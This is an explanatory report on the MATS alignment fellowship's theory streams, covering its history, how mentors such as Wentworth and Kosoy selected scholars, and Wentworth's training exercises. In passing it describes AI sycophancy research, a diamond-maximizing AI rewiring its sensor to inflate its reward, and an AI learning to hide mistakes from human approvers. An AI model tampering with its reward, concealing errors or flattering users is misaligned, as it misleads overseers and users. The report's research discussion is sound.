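# Theory streams in the MATS program and what became of their scholars

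## What MATS is and what counts as a theory stream

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them want. It gets harder as the systems get more capable, because people can no longer check everything a system does.

MATS is a research fellowship in which newcomers to alignment work under an established researcher for ten to twelve weeks. It has offices in Berkeley, California, and London. Its organizers reported in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that 446 people had taken part over four years. MATS now calls participants fellows, but for most of its history it called them scholars, and many mentors still do.

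### A program in alignment theory

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 with the narrower purpose of producing more alignment theorists. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group that studies threats to human survival, ran the pilot with a single mentor, Evan Hubinger. He was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit with a long history of mathematical work on alignment. The recruits came from an introductory AI safety course organized from Cambridge. They spent ten hours a week for six weeks working through Hubinger's reading list, and each rewrote and extended an existing piece of alignment research, usually a blog post. Hubinger read the results and decided who would go on to two months of original research on problems from his own list. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended three grants totaling $195,000 for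 the program. That cohort had five people, according to one of them, the physicist Ryan Kidd, who spoke to Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety*.

MATS lists Kidd and Christian Smith as its co-founders, but Kidd says Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop founded the pilot. Kidd gave them a list of recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next round. Zhang then left to help start the Center for AI Safety, while Warlop stayed for one more program. Smith joined soon afterwards, and he and Kidd have led the organization since.

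Theory was still the stated aim for the second cohort. Kidd, Warlop and Zhang (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, argued that working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn to do alignment theory, and they hoped that scholars who shared housing and offices would grow into a community of theorists. But they used "theory" loosely, so a scholar from the "alignment theory" years was not necessarily a theorist. Their six mentors included John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical account of how minds form concepts, but also Beth Barnes and Leo Gao, who worked largely on language models. MATS also lists among that summer's output a study of odd strings of text that made GPT models misbehave, which is far from theory.

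The program's name changed in stages to match its contents. "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars" (ML stands for machine learning) had become "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" by the time of *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The added ampersand made theory one of the program's two subjects instead of its only one. Vivian Ha (2025), of the operations staff, still signed with that name in November 2025. By May 2026 the initials stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, the name used in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned statistical analysis of five cohorts of applications.

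MATS numbers its cohorts, starting with the pilot as 1.0. Two cohorts a year followed, and up to 10.0 (summer 2026) the even numbers are summer cohorts and the odd numbers are winter ones. Cohort 11.0, which runs from September 28 to December 4, 2026, is the first in autumn, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* presents it as part of a move to three cohorts a year. A number ending in .1 marks an extension, so 3.1 is the period of further research that followed 3.0.

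Winter cohorts are easy to mix up because people label them by either of the two years they span. *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) invited applications for a "Winter 2022 Cohort", and the same people appear in MATS's *Winter 2023*. Both labels refer to cohort 3.0. The program grew quickly, from 31 scholars and seven mentors in cohort 2.0 to 58 scholars and 17 mentors in 3.0, and it made about 120 offers for 10.0.

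A *stream* is one mentor or group of mentors, their research agenda, and the scholars they take on in a given cohort. A *track* is a set of streams in one broad area. Streams are the older unit. Kidd, Warlop and Smith already described MATS 3.0 as several streams running in parallel, one for each agenda. Tracks are used in recent admissions and change between cohorts. Cohort 10.0 had five, and 11.0 has seven: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. MATS describes Empirical as the largest.

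### One scholar's way through

Applicants for autumn 2026 fill in a general application, which should take an hour or two, and pick one or more tracks. Those who advance choose as many streams within those tracks as they like. Depending on the mentors, they may then face interviews, work tests or requests for writing samples. In 2022 there was no general stage, and applicants applied directly to mentors by answering questions each mentor had written.

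Earlier MATS scholars began with a training phase. In summer 2022 they did four weeks of online reading at about ten hours a week, then a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor to test the fit. Only those who passed went on to eight weeks in Berkeley. Cohort 3.0 had six weeks of online training before its two months there. Scholars in the autumn 2026 cohort begin full-time research immediately, though some streams still have a trial period. Ha announced that for summer 2026 Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, planned to put about 32 people through five weeks online and keep about eight for the twelve-week program.

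Scholars work forty hours a week for ten weeks and receive a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals. About halfway through, they submit a research plan, and at the end they present their work to the rest of the cohort at a symposium. They can also apply for an extension of six to twelve months of funded research, which starts roughly two weeks after the main program and can be done in Berkeley, in London or remotely. In MATS 3.0, the extension was two months and required the mentor's approval.

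The extension matters a good deal for theorists. MATS tells applicants to the Theory track that theoretical work usually takes longer than experimental work, and that it expects many of them to still be refining their results after the program ends. The theory scholars of 2022 and early 2023 had eight weeks, so we can infer little about a scholar or mentor from the lack of a theorem at the closing presentation.

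Mentors must give each scholar at least an hour a week and answer messages in between. Some give more. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Berkeley non-profit that studies neural networks mathematically, scholars work in the center's offices and often see their mentor for two or three hours a week. Mentors also supply most of the direction. In MATS 3.0 they chose the initial research question, and scholars were expected to become more independent over time. Kidd, Warlop and Zhang called the design "mentor-centered" and said they preferred scholars to work on the mentor's agenda rather than their own for the first few months. A stream's early results are therefore evidence about the mentor's agenda at least as much as about the scholar.

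Research managers are MATS staff who handle what the mentor has no time for. They meet most scholars weekly, track their progress, help with planning and grant applications, and try to get them unstuck. An earlier form of the job, Scholar Support, began in MATS 3.0. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* explains that MATS created the role partly because scholars would tell someone with no say in their evaluation about problems they would hide from a mentor. The current managers' backgrounds range from plasma physics to ten years in the diplomatic service. They can probably help a scholar more with choosing what to work on than with fixing a gap in a proof.

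### Sorting streams by their evidence

MATS's Theory track only partly defines what counts as a theory stream. Its stated goal is "durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models", and its methods are mainly reasoning and proof. But tracks did not exist in 2.0 or 3.0, when Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, the two mentors whose scholars matter most to this history, first appeared on the mentor lists. The track also overlaps with the Empirical track, and MATS's winter 2027 listing, *Find your fit in AI safety research*, places four of the six Theory streams in both.

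This report classifies streams by the kind of evidence they produce. A *theory stream* is one whose main results are definitions, proofs or conceptual arguments. *Empirical research* is alignment research whose main evidence comes from experiments on trained models. It includes most interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

Abram Demski's summer 2026 stream is clearly a theory stream. It belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, learn and trust one another. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the stream's subject as the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system. In his version of this question, Demski asks when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another, and the answer would be a theorem.

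*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a finished paper from 3.0, is an example of such an answer. Two scholars, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, wrote it with Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome, and a proper one gives the best average reward for honesty. Under the common quadratic rule, a forecaster who announces probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)² if the event occurs and *p*² if it doesn't. When the true chance is some fixed *q*, the average loss is smallest at *p* = *q*.

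The four authors asked what happens when announcing a forecast changes the chance of the event, as a public forecast about the stock market can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that announcing *p* makes the chance 0.1 + 0.5*p*. Only an announcement of 0.2 matches the chance it produces, and the authors call this a fixed point. Its average loss is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Announcing 0 produces a chance of 0.1 and an average loss of 0.1, which is the lowest possible. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing 0 while believing the chance is 0.1.

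The paper proves more generally that the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes, and it bounds the size of the error. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has limited influence, the authors show how to build scoring rules whose best reports are arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They prove that this is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes. They also ran numerical simulations, in part to see how tight the bounds are, but these involved no trained model and the theorems don't depend on them.

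Anthropic's stream in autumn 2026 is entirely empirical. Its mentors pitch projects on large language models, the scholars try some out for about a week, and the work usually leads to a paper with the scholar as first or joint first author. A finished example of empirical work comes from MATS 3.0, where the scholar Meg Tong worked with Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, about the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. The team tested five leading assistants on four kinds of writing task and found the tendency in all five. They then analyzed existing data on which responses people prefer and found that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views.

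One paper measured sycophancy in five assistants, and it would take another experiment to show whether the result holds for the next assistant. The other proves theorems about scoring rules that hold for every forecaster that meets their assumptions, but whether any real system meets them is an open question.

Some work is both theoretical and empirical. In cohort 2.0, Bilal Chughtai, with Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, trained small networks to combine the elements of a finite group. For the symmetries of a triangle, for example, a network might be given a flip followed by a turn and have to output the single move that has the same effect. Representation theory, a branch of algebra, replaces each move with a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to making two moves in a row. The researchers used this to derive an algorithm that a network could use for any finite group. They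 then examined the insides of trained networks, found the algorithm, and confirmed it by disabling parts of the networks. The mathematics described the whole family of circuits that the networks learned, but the researchers could not use it to predict which of those circuits a particular network would learn, or in what order.

Paul Riechers and Adam Shai run a current stream of this sort. Their theory starts from an ideal predictor of a sequence whose source has hidden states. The predictor assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every symbol. Each set of probabilities is a point in a geometric figure (a triangle, if there are three states), and the points that occur can be calculated mathematically. Riechers and Shai report that networks trained only to predict the next piece of text have the same geometry in their activations, the intermediate numbers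 a network computes before its output.

A fair test for such cases is to remove the experiments and see what remains. Chughtai's paper would still have an algorithm, but no reason to think that any network uses it. Riechers and Shai's work would keep some mathematics of prediction but lose its claim about neural networks. This report therefore counts both as empirical, however small the networks and however much algebra went into the prediction. It labels such cases "borderline" so that readers who would rather call them theory can reclassify them. Work that involves training networks can still count as theory. Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, who study when an AI system can prove that its output is correct, train tiny models to test their intuitions, but their main products are definitions and constructions, so their stream counts as theory even though MATS lists it under both tracks.

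The same test applies to the jobs scholars took afterwards. A mathematician who leaves Wentworth's stream to test theorems on small networks counts as having moved to empirical research, even if her daily work has hardly changed. The number who stayed in theory is therefore lower than it would be under a looser definition.

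## How theory mentors chose their scholars

In its first years, MATS let mentors choose their scholars using written questions. In the summer of 2022, each mentor's questions had to be good enough to identify people the mentor would be happy to work with, and applicants had to answer the questions of every mentor they applied to. The organizers explained in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* that mentors' time limited the program, so they would rather reject a strong applicant than accept a weak one. Rejection that summer was therefore weak evidence that an applicant was bad at theory.

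The winter round worked the same way. *SERI MATS Program* warned that some mentors' questions could be quite hard and that one strong application might be better than several moderate ones. Each stream judged applicants on their answers and research experience, regardless of how they had done elsewhere. People could also apply without a mentor by submitting their own research proposal, though the organizers expected to be choosier about those. Acceptance in November 2022 only secured a place in the online training. The two months in Berkeley were for "select scholars", so mentors could choose again after watching people work.

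### Diamonds and an infinite computer

The question sheets that John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy wrote do not seem to be publicly available. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*, a forum post from October 2022, reprints all four problems from a neighboring stream run by Hebbar and Nate Soares of MIRI. Hebbar and Soares described the problems as basically research questions, advised applicants to concentrate on one or two, and said MIRI would probably pay around $5,000 for excellent answers.

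In the first problem, the applicant picks a published proposal for aligning an AI and a specific job for that AI, such as guarding a diamond in a vault. The applicant then describes the training in detail and tests the plan against two or three arguments from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. This seems to test whether someone can turn a general argument into a prediction about a particular system, and it rewards finding flaws in the argument as well as in the plan. In the third problem, applicants summarize a long technical post in at most 100 words, then use up to 100 more to explain what would have to be true of the world for the idea to work. Hebbar and Soares used it mainly to find good explainers. In the fourth, applicants analyze one point in Yudkowsky's case for pessimism or in the replies to it.

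Every applicant had to attempt either the first problem or the second, and the second is the most purely theoretical on the sheet. It simplifies alignment by giving the applicant an arbitrarily fast computer with as much memory as they need, and by requiring the AI only to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe rather than serve human values. The applicant has to describe a scheme for doing this, ideally in detailed pseudocode, and write down every difficulty they encounter, including the ideas that failed. According to Hebbar and Soares, the question largely tests whether applicants can think concretely.

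Brute force is the natural first attempt. Treat every computer program *h* as a guess about how the world works, one that takes in the AI's actions and puts out the camera readings the AI would get. Throw away the programs that disagree with the readings so far. Give each survivor a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. Then go through every possible plan *π* and choose the one with the largest value of

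Σ 2^(−length of *h*) × D(*h*, *π*),

where the sum runs over the surviving programs and D(*h*, *π*) is the amount of diamond in the world that *h* describes if the AI follows *π*. On a real computer this is hopeless, but here the search costs nothing. (Some programs never finish, and a careful applicant would say what to do about them, perhaps by capping the number of steps and then raising the cap.)

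Everything in that scheme except D is a few lines of code. The surviving programs are strings of instructions that happen to reproduce the camera readings. Nobody wrote them, and none has a variable labeled "diamond". The applicant could define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four others in a certain lattice, and that would work if *h* simulated atoms one at a time. If *h* tracks quantum fields instead, or something physicists haven't thought of, the definition doesn't apply to anything in it.

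If an applicant skips D and has the AI maximize the predicted reading of a warehouse sensor that weighs the diamonds, the AI may rewire the sensor instead of making diamond. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one plan makes 1,000 tonnes of diamond and the sensor shows 1,000, while another makes none but rewires the sensor to show a million. The AI picks the second plan because its predicted reading is higher. An applicant might then propose a neural network trained to recognize diamond. Hebbar and Soares apparently anticipated this, because six days before the deadline they added a note requiring anyone who used deep learning to specify the network and its training and explain why it would generalize as claimed.

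The infinite computer is also part of the universe it is modeling. A program that describes the universe completely has to describe that computer too, including the computer running that same program. The formula above leaves this out and treats the AI as if its actions came from outside the universe.

With unlimited computing power and such a simple goal, an engineer's skill at working with limited resources is of little use. The remaining problem is how to tie a goal to something inside a world model that nobody designed. Alignment researchers call a version of this problem ontology identification. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth (2022) wrote that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all arrived at essentially this problem by very different paths.

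Wentworth gave his winter trainees a very similar exercise. They imagined a computer on a USB stick that returns the output of any program within microseconds, then tried to write a program for it that would, for example, find the structures in a neural network that correspond to human concepts. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* was written by a trainee who could not think how to begin. That trainee had already passed Wentworth's application, so its questions can't have been a strict test of this kind of thinking.

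### What Wentworth and Kosoy looked for

Wentworth thought theorists were the hardest people to pick. He wrote that plenty of machine-learning experience on a résumé was usually a decent sign of a good experimenter, and good writers could show samples. But theoretical skill was hard to see from outside, especially in people who explain themselves badly, as he thought most aspiring theorists did. If he was right, written questions can make an applicant with a good idea and muddled prose look much like one with no idea. To address the problem, in summer 2022 Wentworth put each theorist in a team of three with an experimenter and someone whose job was to draw ideas out and write them up.

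Kosoy demanded more evidence before anyone started. Applicants to her winter 2023–24 stream, announced on October 31, 2023, had to solve a set of mathematical problems. MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes her ideal candidates as people who had proved difficult original theorems, had turned vague ideas into rigorous statements, and could find earlier work and fill gaps in their own knowledge. She wanted a background in the theory of computation, probability, general topology and functional analysis, and counted seven other fields, including control theory and category theory, as a bonus. Candidates also needed experience writing up mathematics in a crisp academic style.

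A problem sheet is a good test of whether someone can find a proof, and it is fairly hard to bluff. Testing whether they can make a vague idea precise is harder, because a problem clear enough to mark has usually been made precise already, unless the examiner leaves it vague on purpose.

Kosoy used much the same criteria when she planned a program outside MATS. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) expected the typical applicant to be a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. She required experience proving non-trivial original theorems, but not credentials, and thought a strong candidate would have at least one paper or something comparable. All applicants would take a mathematics test. She expected to accept two to four people and reported modest interest so far, but later canceled that year's program for lack of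 funding.

Those two to four places, which were never filled, are the closest thing in the public record to an intake figure for a single theory mentor. There are no published figures for how many people applied to Wentworth or Kosoy at MATS, or how many each turned away, so nobody can calculate how selective either stream was. MATS's overall acceptance rate is a poor substitute, because a stream that requires original theorems may attract few applicants and still reject most of them.

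### From mentors' questions to central review

Applications still included mentor-specific questions after the first theory streams. *SERI MATS*, the call for summer 2023, told applicants to prepare answers for each stream, and *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* still described many of the questions as challenging. But MATS wasn't satisfied with the results, and *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* announced changes that included "filtering better during the application process".

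Growth put the selection system under strain, and by summer 2024 there were 40 mentors to apply to. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who got interview invitations from twelve of them and offers from five, which was apparently unusual, and who then went elsewhere. For the winter 2025–26 cohort, MATS required a common pre-application before the stream applications. Mentors judged applicants mainly on what they had written for that mentor's stream, though they could also read what applicants had sent to other streams. Some streams added coding tests or interviews.

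*MATS fellow selection* describes summer 2026 as the first cohort with a fully central review. The analysis is unsigned and may not be an official MATS publication, so its details need some caution. In its account, a language model did much of the early sorting by screening about 2,200 applications and then grading the remaining applicants' materials against written rubrics. Applicants chose particular streams only after this grading, and the mentors of those streams then ranked them. About 120 applicants, or roughly one in eighteen, received offers, and about 63 more were put on a waiting list.

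MATS describes broadly the same process for its autumn 2026 round. After the general application, people apply to streams and complete an evaluation for each track they chose. MATS then reviews applicants centrally, and only those it advances go on to the streams' own tests, final interviews and offers.

The new order saves mentors a lot of reading, and applicants no longer need to write several long answers before anyone has looked at their applications. But it may hurt theory streams, because an odd application with a promising idea now has to pass a general review before a mentor sees it. In 2022 a mentor could notice such an idea by reading a stranger's attempt at the mentor's own problem.

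### Philosophical skill times mathematical skill

For the Theory track, MATS wants "serious mathematical maturity" and a willingness to stay with problems where finding the right formalization is part of the work. Applicants must also be fluent in some kind of formal reasoning, and able to direct their own work on open-ended questions and write clearly about abstract ideas. Successful candidates have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science and physics, formal philosophy, and economic theory. But MATS says an applicant's field matters less than evidence that they can do hard formal work, preferably in writing that reviewers can read.

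That last preference conflicts with Wentworth's experience. If promising theorists mostly explain themselves poorly, a track that selects for clear writing will miss some of them. The preference is still understandable, since reviewers can't credit an argument they can't follow.

Individual streams' criteria differ greatly from the general ones. The Alignment Research Center wants a strong mathematical background. A stream that builds simplified models of deep learning needs people who know statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. The mentor of a stream on how intelligent agents model, threaten and merge with one another sets no required qualifications and looks for "very clear and curious thinking". Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, whose stream is a borderline case under this report's definition, will take either a mathematical modeler or an engineer.

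Abram Demski, who works on when one learning system can justifiably trust another, tells applicants that fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Multiplying the skills means that weakness in one limits the value of the other, whereas adding them would let strength in one make up for weakness in the other. If both are scored from 0 to 10, an applicant with 9 for philosophy and 1 for mathematics has a product of 9, while an applicant with 5 for each has a product of 25, even though both sums are 10. The first applicant would double the product to 18 by gaining one point in mathematics, but would raise it only to 10 by gaining one in philosophy.

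Demski's reasons are consistent with multiplying the two skills. A philosopher with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce or check proofs. A mathematician with no philosophy might not know which assumptions and theorems are worth having, and could spend the summer proving things that have no bearing on trust. Taken literally, the rule would give that mathematician a score of zero, but Demski says either extreme could still be an "OK fit", so the product is a rule of thumb.

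Wentworth had also found it hard to recruit people with even two of the skills he wanted, so he spread those skills across a team, whereas Demski is looking for both skills in one person.

### How empirical applicants were scored

In summer 2026, the empirical track used a formula much closer to a sum. According to *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, part of the same unsigned analysis, research skills make up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Technical execution is half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Mathematics therefore makes up 7% of the total score (0.35 × 0.20), compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering.

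The formula's only multiplier lowers the scores of applicants whose research is outside the streams they want. Research experience counts in full if it relates directly to those streams, at 85% if it is adjacent and at 60% if it is distant. A pure mathematician who can't program and whose research is distant would score 52 out of 100, even with top marks for research, mathematics and soft skills (30 + 7 + 15). Someone with no mathematics and top marks for everything else would score 93, though Demski's rule would put that person near the bottom.

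Applicants reached the streams based on their score, and mentors then applied their own preferences. According to the analysis, mentors in empirical interpretability streams gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skill, while those in streams on overseeing and controlling AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. Interpretability was probably the easiest way in for a mathematician who wanted to do empirical work.

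None of these selection methods predicts performance very well. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows, which it describes as covering domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. It concludes that application features explain at most about 25% of the variance in those ratings. At 25%, predictions based on the application would have a typical error only about 13% smaller than guessing the average rating for everyone. The 25% is not a strict maximum, since the figures for individual cohorts are 8% for 7.0, 34% for 8.0 and 26% for 9.0. Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission well but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings.

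Those correlations may be weak partly because MATS only has ratings for people it admitted. If selection has already removed everyone below some level of skill, the differences among those admitted will explain less. The figures also come from cohorts chosen long after Wentworth's and Kosoy's first scholars. They give some reason to doubt that any mentor can predict a newcomer's research from an application, but they can't show whether a page of original proof would predict it better than a coding test.

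### Commitment before admission

If mentors picked people who were already set on theory, a later count of theorists would partly reflect that selection and be weaker evidence of MATS's effect on them. In the 2022 calls, applicants were asked for strong motivation to pursue a career in alignment and as much knowledge of the field as an introductory course would give. An applicant could meet both criteria with no preference between proofs and experiments.

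The theory questions also filtered applicants. Few people would spend days on questions about infinite computers and diamonds unless they had some liking for that kind of problem, and applicants who had already read Yudkowsky's arguments had an advantage. Kosoy's requirements went further. People who have proved difficult original theorems have usually spent years on theoretical work before they apply, and in her 2025 plan she also wanted applicants to be at least considering a long-term career in alignment research. If most of her scholars still do theory, that may be in good part because they were already theorists when they arrived.

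Wentworth's intake was more mixed. His teams in summer 2022 needed experimenters as well as theorists, so a participant from that stream who now runs experiments may have planned to all along. In the winter cohort, the trainee who had been stumped by the USB-stick exercise reported learning during the six weeks, after being selected, that they preferred theory and writing to experiment. Commenting on the trainee's account, Wentworth said that he had run his workshop on making conjectures before with "differently-selected people", and that the winter group had needed different help. Many of them had turned an intuitive concept into mathematics but never made a provable claim about it. People already committed to theory would probably have had more practice at that.

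A Wentworth scholar who became a theorist is better evidence that MATS can produce theorists than a Kosoy scholar who was already a theorist and remained one. It would still help to know what happened to the applicants Wentworth turned down, but public sources rarely name them.

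## John Wentworth's streams: training method and results

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) guessed that many different kinds of mind would arrive at most of the high-level concepts people use, such as "tree" and "temperature", because these concepts reflect the structure of the physical world.

The temperature of a gas depends only on the average energy of its molecules, though a liter of air holds more than 10²² of them, each with its own energy. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses an average like this as its example of an abstraction. If the energies are X₁ to Xₙ and their average is Y, then a thermometer reading might be Z = Y + N, where N is random noise. The gas affects Z only through its temperature, so anyone who knows Y learns nothing more about Z from the individual energies. For example, three molecules with energies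 1, 2 and 6 have the same average as three with energies 3, 3 and 3, so any difference between their thermometer readings would come from noise.

Someone who samples the molecules in one corner of a room will also get nearly the same average as someone who samples the opposite corner. One mathematical version of the hypothesis treats a natural abstraction as information, like this average, that an observer could recover from many separate parts of a system.

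A mind that can't keep track of 10²² numbers has good reason to keep only their average. But whether the average is a good summary depends on what the mind can sense and what it cares about. Someone with an instrument that registered single collisions would have details that the average discards, and might prefer another summary. Temperature is also an easy case because physicists already have the equations for it, and nobody has equations like that for honesty or harm.

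If the hypothesis holds for such concepts too, the diamond problem from the application exercises gets easier. An AI's world model should then contain something close to our idea of a diamond, and researchers would only have to find it. Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format. He also wanted theorems about which minds learn which abstractions in which environments.

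Wentworth mentored in at least two cohorts, summer 2022 (2.0) and winter 2022–23 (3.0), but I found no published headcount for his stream in either. In *MATS Models* he mentions about 15 people working on one group exercise in the summer. If they were all his scholars, they would have been nearly half of that cohort's 31, which seems high for one of seven mentors. Some may have been visitors from other streams or people still in training. He had at least five trainees in the winter, counting the names on one shared exercise document and the person who kept a training diary, but mentors chose again after the training, so fewer may have gone on to Berkeley.

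### A theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator"

Each of Wentworth's summer 2022 teams consisted of a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a word that combines "facilitator" with "distiller", someone who turns difficult research into clear writing. He had several arguments for this arrangement, most of which came from other people.

Wentworth took the first from Jason Crawford's account of the transistor's invention. Researchers noticed something odd in semiconductors, proposed a theory to explain it, built a device based on the theory, and found that it didn't behave as predicted, which gave them something new to explain. He described this in terms of information, where a bit is the amount that halves the possibilities. With about a trillion candidate theories (2⁴⁰), a researcher needs 40 bits to single out one, and most of those bits have to come from looking at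 the world.

Looking at everything doesn't work either. A machine with 100 on/off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, far too many to try. A theory that only three particular switches matter leaves eight settings to test. Since there are 161,700 ways to pick three switches out of 100, a correct theory of this kind provides about 17 bits of information before anyone tests a setting.

Wentworth concluded that experiments should provide a way of looking at a system instead of answering a yes-or-no question, since a yes or no gives at most one bit. That limit applies only on average, because an outcome that a researcher gave a 1-in-1,024 chance is worth ten bits if it happens. Such results are rare, though, and his advice still seems sound. He suggests looking at the largest singular values of a matrix inside a neural network, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.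 If one value is much larger than the others, nearly everything is passing through a single channel, and a researcher who looks at the whole list may also notice things nobody had asked about. A recording of an entire training run would supply far more bits, but few of them would be relevant to any theory.

This argument shows that research needs both theory and observation, but not that different people should supply them. One person can do both, as many physicists do. Wentworth's reason for dividing the work is that people with both skills are hard to recruit. The drawback is that the theorist's 17 bits are useless until the experimentalist understands them.

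For his second argument, Wentworth credits Nate Soares with the claim that the hard step in theory, turning a vague intuition into a precise argument, involves at most two people, the second only as a facilitator. (Wentworth adds that he hadn't asked Soares whether this was a fair description.) The facilitator asks for examples and repeats the idea back, but doesn't offer ideas or point out flaws, because that could easily lead the other person to drop a half-formed intuition and adopt someone else's.

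Wentworth gives no cases to support the limit of two, so it rests on his and Soares's experience. Even if the limit is right, it supports a temporary role more than a permanent one. Two theorists could take turns, as they did in Wentworth's workshops. The ban on criticism also has to end at some point, since a facilitator who sees that an idea is wrong will eventually do more good by saying so.

Eli Tyre had the idea of combining facilitation with writing, and had in mind people who could both explain research and help two people find the source of a disagreement. Wentworth thinks both jobs consist mainly of keeping track of another person's mental picture and matching one's own to it. I think most editors would recognize that, but he doesn't mention that a facilitator can ask the speaker what they mean, while a writer has to guess where an absent reader will get lost.

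Wentworth's rule is that when more than three people work on the same thing, either they split it into parts or somebody just watches. Four can work but usually isn't better, and five is usually worse because subgroups form. The rule is plausible, since three people have three pairs to keep in agreement and five people have ten. But if the delicate step in theory needs only two people, the experimentalist just watches during that step.

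In practice the roles were loose. Wentworth wanted everyone to do everything some of the time, and the person with a given role only had to make sure that job got done when nobody else was doing it. This makes the plan more sensible but harder to test, because a loose team of specialists looks much like a team of generalists. He also had no teams without roles for comparison.

### Six weeks of workshops

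The fullest record of the training is *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a day-by-day account by Rohan, the winter trainee who was stumped by the USB-stick exercise. The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour, for a total of perhaps 30 hours. Everyone did experiment, writing and theory in turn instead of being divided by role.

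Trainees began the first week by pairing up to find something about alignment they disagreed on. After talking for ten minutes, they changed partners and had to find a new disagreement. Rohan discovered that he mostly had no views of his own on alignment. Over the next two days, the trainees did the game tree (a group exercise in breaking alignment proposals) and the USB-stick exercise.

On the fourth day, Wentworth set up a toy-car track on a table and asked groups to work out where to place a cup on the floor so that a metal ball rolling off the track would land in it, ideally on the first attempt. A textbook calculation that treats the ball as a frictionless sliding object can put the cup in the wrong place. If the ball drops 25 centimeters along the ramp and leaves it horizontally, one meter above the floor, that calculation gives a landing point 1 meter away. A solid ball that rolls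 without slipping lands only about 85 centimeters away, because two-sevenths of its energy goes into spinning.

In week two, the trainees did experiments. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then studied how its error changed as they altered its parameters. One way to do this is with the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. For a toy network with two parameters and the error (*a* + *b* − 1)², the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction in which *a* rises and *b* falls by the same amount, which leaves the error unchanged. A trained network can have many such directions. The group also read summaries of experimental papers and looked for ways the researchers might have measured something other than what they intended.

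In the writing week, trainees practiced keeping a concrete example in mind while reading. They started with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, according to which any continuous map of a disk to itself leaves at least one point where it was. For example, a rotation leaves the center in place. Each trainee then picked a piece of mathematics slightly beyond their grasp and wrote an explanation of it. A partner read the draft and described what they pictured, which gave the writer some of the feedback they would get from explaining it in person.

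Theory week opened with "boundaries", the idea that an agent has an edge separating it from the rest of the world. Groups of two or three had about ten minutes to define a boundary mathematically with as few assumptions as possible. They then made one group's definition more precise, looked for mistakes in it, and asked what would go wrong if an AI's safety depended on it. Nobody thought they had found the right definition. On later days they looked for unfamiliar examples of familiar concepts, checked which parts of an example could change without affecting the mathematics, and tried to prove a conjecture.

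In the fifth week trainees returned to the game tree and then moved on to strategy. In one exercise they looked for real-world analogies that already provided evidence about an alignment proposal. For debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, the analogy was a jury trial, and Wentworth took the failings of juries as a bad sign. In another exercise they invented instruments that would do for alignment what the microscope did for biology. In the final week they made research plans, and Wentworth commented on the plans in front of the group.

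### Playing the game tree

For the game tree, two or three people share a document. One lists as many alignment proposals as possible, the others write objections underneath, and the first person tries to patch the holes. Wentworth asked for breadth over depth. A small tree might look like this (I made up the entries, apart from the jury comparison):

- Proposal: reward the AI whenever a person approves of what it did.
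  - Objection: people approve of things that look good, so the AI may learn to hide its mistakes.
    - Patch: have a second AI point out the mistakes.
      - Objection: if people's approval also trains the second AI, it may learn to raise only objections that people already find convincing.
        - Patch: let two AIs argue in front of a judge.
          - Objection: juries hear both sides and still get cases wrong.
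- Proposal: find the AI's goal inside the network and replace it.
  - Objection: nobody knows which part of the network stands for "harm".
    - Patch: train a detector on examples that people have labeled as harmful.
      - Objection: the detector may learn "things people would label as harmful", which leaves out any harm that they can't see.
- Proposal: have the AI work out what people want by watching them.
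  - Objection: people make mistakes, and the AI may take a mistake for a preference.
    - Patch: give it a model of human error.
      - Objection: somebody has to say what counts as an error, which takes a description of what the person really wanted.

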